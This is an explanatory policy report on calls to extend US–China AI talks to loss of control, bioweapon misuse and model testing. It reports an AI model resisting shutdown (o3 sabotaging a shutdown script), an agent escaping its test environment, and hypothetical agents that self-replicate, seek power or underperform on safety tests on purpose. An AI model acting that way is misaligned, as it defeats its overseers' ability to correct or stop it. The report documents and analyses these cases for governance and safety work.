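# Calls to widen US–China AI talks beyond nuclear command and control

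## What the 2024 talks covered and who wants them to cover more

The United States and China opened government talks on the risks of artificial intelligence in May 2024. Six months later, their presidents agreed on one concrete point, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then did not return to the subject until 2026. Some scientists, policy researchers and former officials in both countries think the talks should also cover other issues, mainly AI systems that escape their operators' control, the use of AI to make biological weapons, and the testing of the most capable models.

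Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and systems a state uses to decide on, order and prevent the use of nuclear weapons. It includes the check a missile crew makes to confirm that a launch order comes from the president. Specialists call it NC3 when they include communications.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so the models that qualify change quickly. The Beijing organisation Concordia AI gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as examples in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Scott Singer named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026).

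Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The advocates worry about a case that nobody can contain. Tsinghua CISS, a security-policy centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites reports of a small case in which an OpenAI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. An open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI helped to contain it.

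Biological misuse is the use of AI to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen or toxin. For example, someone with little laboratory training might use a chatbot to get working instructions for growing a virus.

Diplomats also sort talks by who attends. Track 1 talks are between governments, such as the 2024 meeting in Geneva. Track 2 talks are unofficial meetings between experts. In October 2025, for instance, American and Chinese former officials, academics and industry figures met in Beijing for four days of off-the-record talks on semiconductors and other digital matters, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Track 1.5 talks are a hybrid, which *Topics for Track IIs*, from the think tank IAPS, describes as unofficial but with some government officials taking part.

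### Geneva, May 2024

At a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold AI talks. Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which also included people from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

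According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to the talks to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the US to lift its export controls (the rules that keep advanced AI chips out of China). The director of the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested advanced models at the time, also took part. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) infers from the director's presence that the delegations may have discussed catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

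If they did, there is no public record of it. The American summary mentions safe and trustworthy AI in general terms and includes a complaint about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". In the Chinese summary, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in *China's readout*, China calls for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI and states a "stern stance" on American restrictions. Neither summary mentions biology or loss of control. The meeting produced no joint statement or shared project, and the two governments did not arrange a second meeting.

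Most of the known dissatisfaction is American, and some of it is second-hand. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, some people on the US side complained privately that the Chinese delegation leaned towards diplomats and general policy officials and did not seriously engage with frontier risks. A few months later, the US government did not invite China to a meeting of national AI safety institutes it organised in San Francisco.

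The complaint applies more to the leader of the Chinese delegation than to its other members, who included officials from the internet regulator and the industry ministry, both of which deal with AI directly. A second article, Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, suggests another reading, that the Chinese government saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as climate talks had once done. On that view, a calm meeting had some value in itself, but it was probably useless to an American official who had come to discuss how to test dangerous models.

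### The statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says they affirmed a "need to maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The sentence before that says the leaders saw a need to address the risks of AI systems and to improve safety and international cooperation, and the sentence after it calls for prudence and responsibility in developing military AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The US government had already adopted a similar policy for its own forces in 2022, so the statement was news mainly because China had joined.

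Each side committed to the principle that a person, not a machine, decides whether to use a nuclear weapon. The commitment has some value because a government that later handed the decision to software would be breaking its leader's word, and the other government could say so.

The statement has considerable limits, though. The text is an American summary of a conversation, not a document both leaders signed, although an official Chinese summary echoed the point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Affirming a need is also weaker than promising to build, or not to build, any particular system. The leaders did not define human control or mention the software that might inform the decision, such as programs that read early-warning sensors, rank targets or recommend a response. If an AI system mistook a satellite launch for an incoming missile and a president ordered a strike because of that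 error, the order would not breach the statement, because a human would have made the decision.

Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua CISS, wants to extend the principle to Britain, France and Russia and to specify how it would work in practice, because Sun considers a total ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic.

The statement provides no means of verification, such as inspections or data exchange, and no body to hear complaints. A writer for China-US Focus sees this as a general weakness of unilateral statements on AI, because even when two governments make them in parallel, neither can check or enforce what the other has said.

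People who follow the talks closely disagree about how much they achieved. Concordia AI counts the nuclear statement as a concrete result of the dialogue that began in Geneva, and cites Sullivan's view that it laid a foundation for broader cooperation on AI safety. Singer judges that Geneva failed to deliver meaningful progress. They differ partly because they use different standards. The talks showed that two rivals could agree on a statement about AI, but Singer's test is whether the two governments began to manage the most extreme risks of frontier models, and there is no public sign that they did. They held no further formal talks on AI risk until 2026, when Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to restart them.

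### The advocates

The people who want the talks to cover more have no common organisation or programme, and some of them would reject each other's terms. Singer, for example, rules out any easing of chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai insists that China would not accept risk assessments "defined unilaterally by the US". But everyone calling for wider talks believes that some dangers of advanced AI threaten both countries, whoever builds the system.

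Scientists meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convene and a non-profit called the Safe AI Forum organises. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, 24 experts signed a statement on red lines, meaning things an AI system must never do. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* lists Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. People from the Chinese AI companies Zhipu AI and ByteDance also signed, though the statement did not bind either company. The scientists have technical standing because several of them helped invent the methods they now warn about.

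Concordia AI, which Brian Tse leads, studies AI safety in China and explains it to foreigners. It and Shanghai AI Lab, a leading Chinese research laboratory, wrote a framework for managing severe AI risks. Much of what English-speaking readers know about Chinese debates on AI safety comes through Concordia AI's newsletter and databases. These are valuable sources, but Concordia AI has also published its own proposals for working with China on AI governance and wants this cooperation to happen.

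Singer and Matt Sheehan work on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Singer co-directs its China AI Initiative and convenes Track 2 talks, so he has a professional stake in dialogue. Sheehan is known for a more modest idea, "safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer while the two exchange information.

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, had both worked on nuclear strategy before they turned to AI. In October 2023, the month before Kissinger died, they published an essay urging the two governments to begin talks on limiting AI's dangers. The essay preceded the Woodside summit by a month and the nuclear statement by more than a year, so it was not a criticism of that statement's scope.

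On the Chinese side, Fu Ying has the most diplomatic standing. She is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, signed the Beijing red lines, and urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow subjects on which the two countries' interests overlap. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* warns that such views are not government policy, although they help shape the debate inside China. These scholars gained some institutional backing in February 2025, when a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

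### The unofficial dialogues

Many of these people know each other from Track 2 meetings. In May 2024 Concordia AI counted eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, only two of which focused on frontier AI safety. Most participants were foreign policy and military experts, with few scientists, company representatives or biosecurity specialists.

By September 2026 Concordia AI had counted 12 Track 2 dialogues, according to Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety. The two counts may not be directly comparable, because the earlier one included Track 1.5, and both cover China and the West as a whole. Still, they suggest that unofficial talks grew while official ones did not. The gap in biology also began to narrow in April 2024, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, started a forum on AI and biology with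 Chinese participants.

The longest-running example is a dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua CISS. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, said at a Brookings (2025) event that it began in October 2019. Private foundations fund it, with no money from either government. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, the dialogue's most tangible product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The glossary matters because Chinese has a single word for both "safety" and "security", so negotiators can agree on a text and mean different things by it.

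Track 2 participants can also say what officials cannot, and test ideas that a government may later pick up or ignore. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), credits Track 2 statements on misuse and loss of control with informing official negotiations. But IAPS warns that experts in these talks might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or accidentally reveal what their own country's systems can do.

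Meetings between experts do not remove the disagreement that spoiled the Geneva talks. Geopolitechs, whose author has attended some of these meetings, reports that the Chinese participants focused mainly on chip restrictions, content rules and model registration, while the Americans focused on catastrophic risk and losing control of AI agents. Some Chinese experts asked why a country without a federal AI law should lead a conversation about safety. The Americans pointed to state laws such as California's SB 53 and to existing consumer protection rules.

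People who have negotiated officially with China seem to be more pessimistic than those who have worked in Track 2. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people active in Track 2 work on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics by importance and feasibility. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of a productive government dialogue. The Track 2 group was more hopeful on nearly every topic. The results prove little because the sample was only thirteen people, drawn from one diplomat's contacts and their referrals, but the former officials had taken part in the kind of talks that the advocates want to widen.

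## Why the advocates would add loss of control and biological misuse

The advocates argue that some harms from advanced AI would cross borders, that a model built in either country could cause them, and that private groups as well as states could misuse such a model. They add that neither government can prevent these harms alone. If they are right, each government has a selfish reason to care how the other supervises its AI companies.

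An epidemic is the harm most certain to cross borders, because infected people travel, while toxins poison only the people exposed to them. Economic damage can spread through trade. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cite two academics who think a cyberattack that shut down much of Chinese manufacturing would have global effects like those of the COVID pandemic. The damage from loss of control depends on how far the AI system gets before somebody stops it.

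There is some evidence that models from both countries can be dangerous. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any AI agreement with China, but they describe two American cases that support the advocates' argument. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude Code tool for 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. The hackers broke into about four of them. Earlier that year Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that in 79 of 100 runs OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. When the researchers told the model to allow the shutdown, it still got round the script in seven of 100 runs. The test was artificial and o3 is now an old model, so the result shows that such behaviour can occur, but not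 how often it would in ordinary use.

*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable systems. They release these systems with open weights, so anyone can download the trained model and run it privately. The developer can't then withdraw the model or see what people do with it. MacCarthy and Schonander report, without giving figures, that an evaluation of one such model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, found it refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. A refusal test measures only a model's safeguards, not whether its answers would have helped anyone.

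The evidence on private misuse is recent. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, says that models now outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab. In September 2026 Anthropic published its first documented cases of misuse that could support bioweapons development, and Google reported one user who had tried to produce a development guide. Nathan Paxton discusses both in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). He warns that using a biological tool reveals almost nothing about what the user intends, but also notes that bioweapons are slow and unpredictable compared with other weapons. AI has clearly made expert help easier to get, but it's much less clear how many people want it for an attack.

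Paxton also worries about states. If Chinese leaders come to see American superiority in AI as a threat, they may also suspect American intentions in biology, and that suspicion could feed an arms race.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that neither government can prevent the harm alone. Each can, on its own, order its companies to test their models and strengthen their safeguards. But no domestic rule can recall an open-weight model that a foreign company has released, or stop an experiment in a foreign laboratory. Each country therefore has a stake in the other's rules, but talks wouldn't necessarily change them. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, quotes Sheehan's narrower claim that leaders who can't see the other side's safety work "will understandably assume the worst".

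### Kissinger and Allison's essay

Loss of control and biological misuse were part of the case for US–China AI talks before the talks began. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) asked whether superhuman machines could threaten humanity's position, and whether AI could end the state's monopoly on mass violence, let small groups make viruses that kill on a scale once possible only for great powers, or erode nuclear deterrence. They admitted that nobody could answer these questions with confidence, but thought the danger great enough for governments to act.

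The advocates' main lesson from the Cold War is that enemies can share narrow interests. The United States and the Soviet Union found such interests even while each was trying to get ahead. Both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Each also feared that terrorists or rogue actors might get hold of a weapon on the other's territory, so the two governments discussed how they secured their arsenals. The equivalent for AI would be for each government to tell the other how it keeps dangerous models away from terrorists.

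Kissinger and Allison reject the most ambitious proposals of the time, including Elon Musk's six-month pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI and Gary Marcus's global governing body. They argue that these repeat nuclear proposals that failed because they required leading states to give up sovereignty. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed that a UN authority should own all atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union refused. They also argue that AI differs from nuclear weapons because private companies build it, inspectors can't count it as they count missiles, and it develops too fast for decades of negotiation.

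Kissinger and Allison made a modest request of Biden and Xi. The two should meet privately, and each should explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise them before the next round. For the longer term, the essay calls for an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. That proposal is hard to reconcile with what Kissinger and Allison wrote about verification, because inspectors need something they can inspect.

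### The Beijing red lines

The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) were more specific, setting out five red lines in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Red line | What the signatories would forbid | Hypothetical case that would cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | An agent copies itself to a rented server that its operators don't know about |
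| Power seeking | Actions that unduly increase the system's own power and influence | An agent hired to tidy a company's files gives itself control of the company's accounts |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, or a breach of the biological or chemical weapons convention | A chatbot gives a terrorist group the expert help it lacked to design a chemical weapon |
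| Cyberattacks | The ability to carry out, autonomously, attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | An agent can break into a bank and empty accounts with nobody directing it |
| Deception | The ability to consistently mislead designers or regulators about whether the system might cross the other lines | A model performs badly on purpose in every safety test, so regulators approve it |

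Replication, power seeking and deception are all forms of loss of control, and biological misuse falls under the list's item on weapons. The list does not cover who may order a nuclear launch, so it hardly overlaps with what Biden and Xi agreed eight months later.

Most of the lines forbid an ability rather than an act. This is strict, since a model could cross one without harming anybody, but it lets testers warn of danger before an accident. Some of the wording is loose. People could disagree about when a system "unduly" gains influence, and the Claude espionage campaign would be hard to judge under the cyberattack line, since software did most of the work and people did the rest.

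Bengio, Hinton, Yao and Fu Ying were among the signatories. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account from the organisers' side, also lists among the participants HongJiang Zhang and Huang Tiejun, the founding and current chairmen of the Beijing Academy of AI, and the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield. The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", though this was not a commitment. The organisers don't name the officials.

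### What Chinese scholars would put on the agenda

By May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing, several Chinese experts had published lists of their own. Concordia AI summarised four of them.

Xiao Qian listed misuse by non-state actors first, citing cyber and biological attacks. She also feared that one country might mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack. Sun Chenghao started with nuclear weapons and added loss of control over AI agents, terrorist misuse and deepfakes. His list is the broadest because it also covers jobs, ethics, and the use of AI for public health and climate change.

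Cai Cuihong preferred a short list of high-risk subjects that did not include biology: cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control in autonomous systems, the protection of critical infrastructure, and red lines for AI in nuclear command. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models or the movement of researchers, which puts her at odds with anyone who sees open-weight models as the main biological danger.

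CICIR, a long-established foreign policy think tank in Beijing, argued that loss of control could set off nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and that only China and the United States have the means to lead a response. It focused more on describing the problem than on proposing an agenda.

All four lists include loss of control or a closely related malfunction. Only Xiao lists biological misuse separately, although Sun's "terrorist misuse" could cover it. Xiao went further in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026), where she called cyber and biological misuse "logical starting points". She would then turn to malfunctions of frontier systems, where she sees room to agree on testing methods. Her last group is AI's effects on society, including children and employment, which she thinks may be the least politically sensitive. Agreement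 on that group could be easy to reach, but it would not address the dangers that worry the scientists.

### How far China shares the concern

The advocates need Chinese institutions to take these dangers seriously, and some do. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab tested recent frontier models for extreme risks in seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. The lab sorted the models into green, yellow and red zones, in order of rising danger. No model reached the red zone, and none reached yellow for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, reached yellow for self-replication or deception.

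Most of these areas match the Beijing red lines, so a leading Chinese laboratory is looking for much the same dangers as the scientists who signed them. The results date from July 2025, however, and models have improved greatly since then. In February 2026 the lab published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers five areas but not biology. It includes harder cyber tests and a study of how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools.

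Concordia AI compares the cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks of models across countries. Its monitoring platform, introduced in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. The rise is worrying, although an index is a constructed score, so the increase doesn't mean that a disaster had become several times more likely.

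Chinese research on these problems is growing. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia AI's 2026 report on AI safety in China counted 57 papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Thorbecke concludes from the same report that Chinese regulators, who once worried mainly about the content AI systems produce, now worry more about the systems' actions. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26* reported that a think tank under the industry ministry added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026.

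Company practice is much less encouraging. Thorbecke cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the past year. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026 and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). For nine models, the results were available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, but a foreign government can't be reassured by tests it never sees. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, has since gone a little further by working with Concordia AI on a guide to managing the risks of open models, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) published as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

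Chinese officials seem to rank the dangers differently from the scientists. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged loss of control but gave it medium-to-low priority because the think tank considered it unlikely in the near term. In Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues' *AI Safety* (2026), a collection of short comments from the Center for European Policy Analysis, Kevin Allison argues that the two governments define risk differently and that Beijing cares above all about protecting the Communist Party. Emily Otto agrees that the definitions differ, but thinks either country would try frantically to stop a self-improving system that had gone wrong. Her point seems to hold even if Allison is right, since a party determined to stay in power has good reason to fear software it can't stop.

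### The case for putting nuclear weapons first

Others would start with nuclear command and control, the easiest subject to agree on. A specialist at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research group, recommended it in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) because "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said that the White House was also interested in it. The former officials in Kimmel's poll also rated nuclear risk highly for feasibility.

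There are good reasons to focus the talks on nuclear command and control. A missile can reach the other side of the world in 30 minutes, and one mistaken launch could kill millions of people, whereas a catastrophic loss of control over AI is still a forecast. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and their governments own the weapons and can give orders to the people who operate them. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, contrasts this with AI, where private companies set much of the pace and profit may conflict with safety. The American and Chinese presidents have also already agreed on a principle that their officials could build on.

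The advocates reply that even the single sentence on nuclear weapons was hard to agree on. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that it took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so by agreeing China visibly departed from Russia's position. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, adds that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating limits while its arsenal is smaller. If nuclear talks have to succeed before talks on other subjects can start, those talks may be delayed for years.

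Sullivan also thinks the nuclear danger is only one of several. He wants sustained, senior-level talks that cover terrorists with AI-designed bioweapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure and, in the longer term, a powerful AI system pursuing aims its makers never intended. His view carries some weight because he was in office when the two countries negotiated the sentence on nuclear weapons.

Kimmel's poll partly supports the advocates. When he combined feasibility with importance, four subjects ranked highest: the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; the risks from non-state actors; and a renewed discussion of nuclear risk. He thinks the first three do well because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly align. Loss of control isn't among the four, so on this small sample,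 the case for discussing biology alongside nuclear weapons from the start is much stronger than the case for including loss of control.

Sun wants to avoid the choice by building on the nuclear consensus. The two governments would extend that principle and work out its details, including red lines that both accept, while also cooperating on non-military dangers such as runaway agents and terrorist misuse. Officials could then begin with a sentence their leaders have already approved. But that sentence concerns weapons that governments own. More detail would produce better rules for missile crews and early-warning software, and the two sides would still have to negotiate rules for private companies' models from scratch.

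### Does the comparison with arms control hold?

Dodge and Hochberg think the comparison with arms control is a "category error". Arms control works by counting weapons and limiting their number, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help to design a protein. An inspector would see no change in any stockpile. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American law would hold American companies to it. They also point to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology and sometimes helped other countries' weapons programmes. They would rather deny China advanced chips.

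The advocates concede much of this. Kissinger and Allison had already written that AI is privately developed, fast-moving and hard to observe. Sullivan accepts that algorithms are harder to count than warheads, that AI's civilian and military uses are harder to separate, and that experts disagree about how far AI will advance. McNamara adds that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is easy to copy once somebody has paid to develop it.

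These advocates conclude that the talks should borrow less from arms control. McNamara recommends graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, a Cold War idea in which one country voluntarily takes a small step and tries to persuade the other to match it. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander propose exchanging technical practices without negotiating any commitments. Cheating would be a minor concern because neither side would have promised anything, but a careless exchange could still give away useful knowledge, as Atoms for Peace did.

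AI models are easy to copy, which is a harder problem for the advocates. Once thousands of people have downloaded a dangerous model, the US and Chinese governments can't get it back even if they agree completely, so any cooperation on biological misuse would have to take effect before a company releases the model.

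## What the advocates want the talks to do

The least demanding proposal is for the two governments to compare how they test models before release, because no one can withdraw a dangerous open model afterward. Other advocates want a hotline for the governments to warn each other about accidents, laws requiring companies to prove their models are safe, or limits on how fast AI advances. The advocates disagree about how much of this is realistic.

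### Exchanging testing methods

Singer wants a narrow conversation about extreme risks, starting with how to test for them. He compares these tests to crash tests for cars, except that a model changes after it goes on sale, because developers update it and users discover new abilities. One early subject would be how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the problem before release.

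Singer would limit what the experts tell each other. They could discuss how a red team works, but not the prompts that get sensitive data out of a model or the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into it. An American tester might say that the team includes virologists and explain how it scores their results, but would keep the virologists' questions and the model's answers secret. Singer also wants the US government to consult AI companies, because they know which details are valuable, but to keep in mind that the companies have their own interests.

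Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes a broader version of this idea, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". The talks would help both governments improve their safety methods, but neither would make its own measures depend on the other's. Sheehan thinks American researchers have more experience testing for extreme risks, while Chinese regulators have spent four years running compulsory registration and testing of models. He thinks American officials could learn from how the Chinese system works, though he doesn't want the United States to copy China's rules, many of which conflict with free speech.

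Each government would therefore share some know-how and receive some. It would also learn how well the other understands the danger. If a Chinese official says that laboratories test for a certain risk, the Americans can ask how, and they would learn something even from a vague answer. Sheehan doesn't expect either side to trust the other's promises, and he admits that a government may understand a risk without acting on it.

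The exchange could also help the other country build more capable models, since working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it.

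A calculation supports him. Suppose a model causes serious accidents in four of every 1,000 risky tasks, and "25 percent safer" means the technique reduces this to three. Suppose also that the extra capability makes each accident 2 percent worse. The expected harm is then 0.75 × 1.02 = 0.765 of what it was, a fall of 23.5 percent. With the same drop in accidents, the technique would do more harm than good only if it made each accident more than a third worse.

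Measuring the two percentages would be much harder. Testers could run a model with and without the technique, on both dangerous and ordinary tasks, but the results would depend on which tasks they chose. An average gain of 2 percent could come from a large gain in virology and none elsewhere. Chinese developers might also find a way to keep the extra capability and drop the safeguard. American testers could check for this in Chinese open-weight models, but Chinese testers couldn't check closed American ones. The calculation also covers only accidents. An American official worried about what China would deliberately do with better AI would count the 2 percent as a loss.

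If experts consider a technical exchange too risky, Sheehan proposes that they discuss broader approaches to testing instead. This would give away less sensitive information, though the experts would also learn less from each other.

MacCarthy and Schonander support Sheehan's approach and would have the talks also cover reliability failures, such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. They would let the experts discuss how to make open models more secure, but they don't want the United States to press China to restrict those models, because China would see the pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry. Avoiding the subject of restrictions might keep China in the talks, but it leaves out the most important decision for biological misuse, which is whether to release a model's weights at all.

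Xiao also wants a joint technical working group, and suggests that it meet online or in third countries so that researchers don't have to worry that taking part will make it harder to travel later.

### An incident channel

Tests will miss some problems, so many advocates also want an incident channel, an agreed line the two governments would use to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The governments announced one in September 2026, but researchers had already published more detailed designs. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026) defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes gradual problems and attacks that clearly come from a state. Using the channel would be voluntary.

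Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent copies itself to rented servers abroad and starts probing the networks of several power companies, one of them Chinese. Under the published designs, the alert might go as follows.

1. **Detection.** The company notices that the agent has opened accounts with a cloud provider. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe a method for spotting such signs early, which Kelly's institute adapted from the practice of intelligence agencies.
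2. **Assessment.** The company tells CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. CAISI decides that the event is an incident because a power cut could endanger lives.
3. **Notification.** The State Department sends a standard form to China's Foreign Ministry and its main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. The form describes what the agent is doing and which servers it is using, and explains that nobody ordered it to do this.
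4. **Response.** The regulator's technicians warn the Chinese power company and block the servers. The Chinese military now has a reason not to treat the intrusion as an American attack.
5. **Review.** Officials from both countries meet later to discuss what went wrong. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, include such reviews in a standing dialogue, which would also agree on definitions and share routine information. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea.

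A warning from the American government would reveal some embarrassing information but give the Chinese government time to protect its power grid. Both countries would benefit if it prevented a military response. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University worries about how quickly such a response could come, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). One country's defensive AI might react automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake this for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

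The alert could fail at the start if the company doesn't notice the escape or doesn't report it. Elmgren and Koh admit that neither country has a well-developed domestic system for reporting AI incidents, but they think waiting for one would take too long.

A hotline could also fail because nobody answers. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Kimmel recounts that during the 2023 balloon incident, the US defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a separate military line, and the Chinese army did not connect the call. Even in normal times, calls on that line need 48 hours' notice. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has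 settled on a response, which can take days.

Elmgren and Koh would therefore give the channel to civilian agencies, use it regularly between emergencies, and send notices straight to technical staff. Regular use should help, but Freeman's explanation applies to the whole Chinese system, so a civilian regulator might also wait for permission. The wait would matter less when the warning comes from the United States, because Chinese technicians can act on a notice without replying to it. But if the agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory, the wait could delay China's warning.

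A government that receives a notice can't be sure it's true, since an attacker could describe a deliberate operation as an accident. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, regards channels for such notices as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other, rather than as arms control. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, objects that the Cold War hotline is a poor model for most AI risk, which, unlike a nuclear arsenal, has no known location or chain of command. Still, a channel could be useful when the AI system belongs to neither government. An earlier proposal in Lawfare describes a scenario in which a third country's AI gathers resources on stock markets and tries to get into critical infrastructure, and China finds out first and has minutes to call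 Washington.

### Red lines enforced at home

Exchanges and warnings do not restrict what companies build, and the scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) wanted governments to go further. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, agreed in Venice in September 2024, calls on developers to show their own country's regulators that their systems will not cross red lines such as those the group drew up in Beijing.

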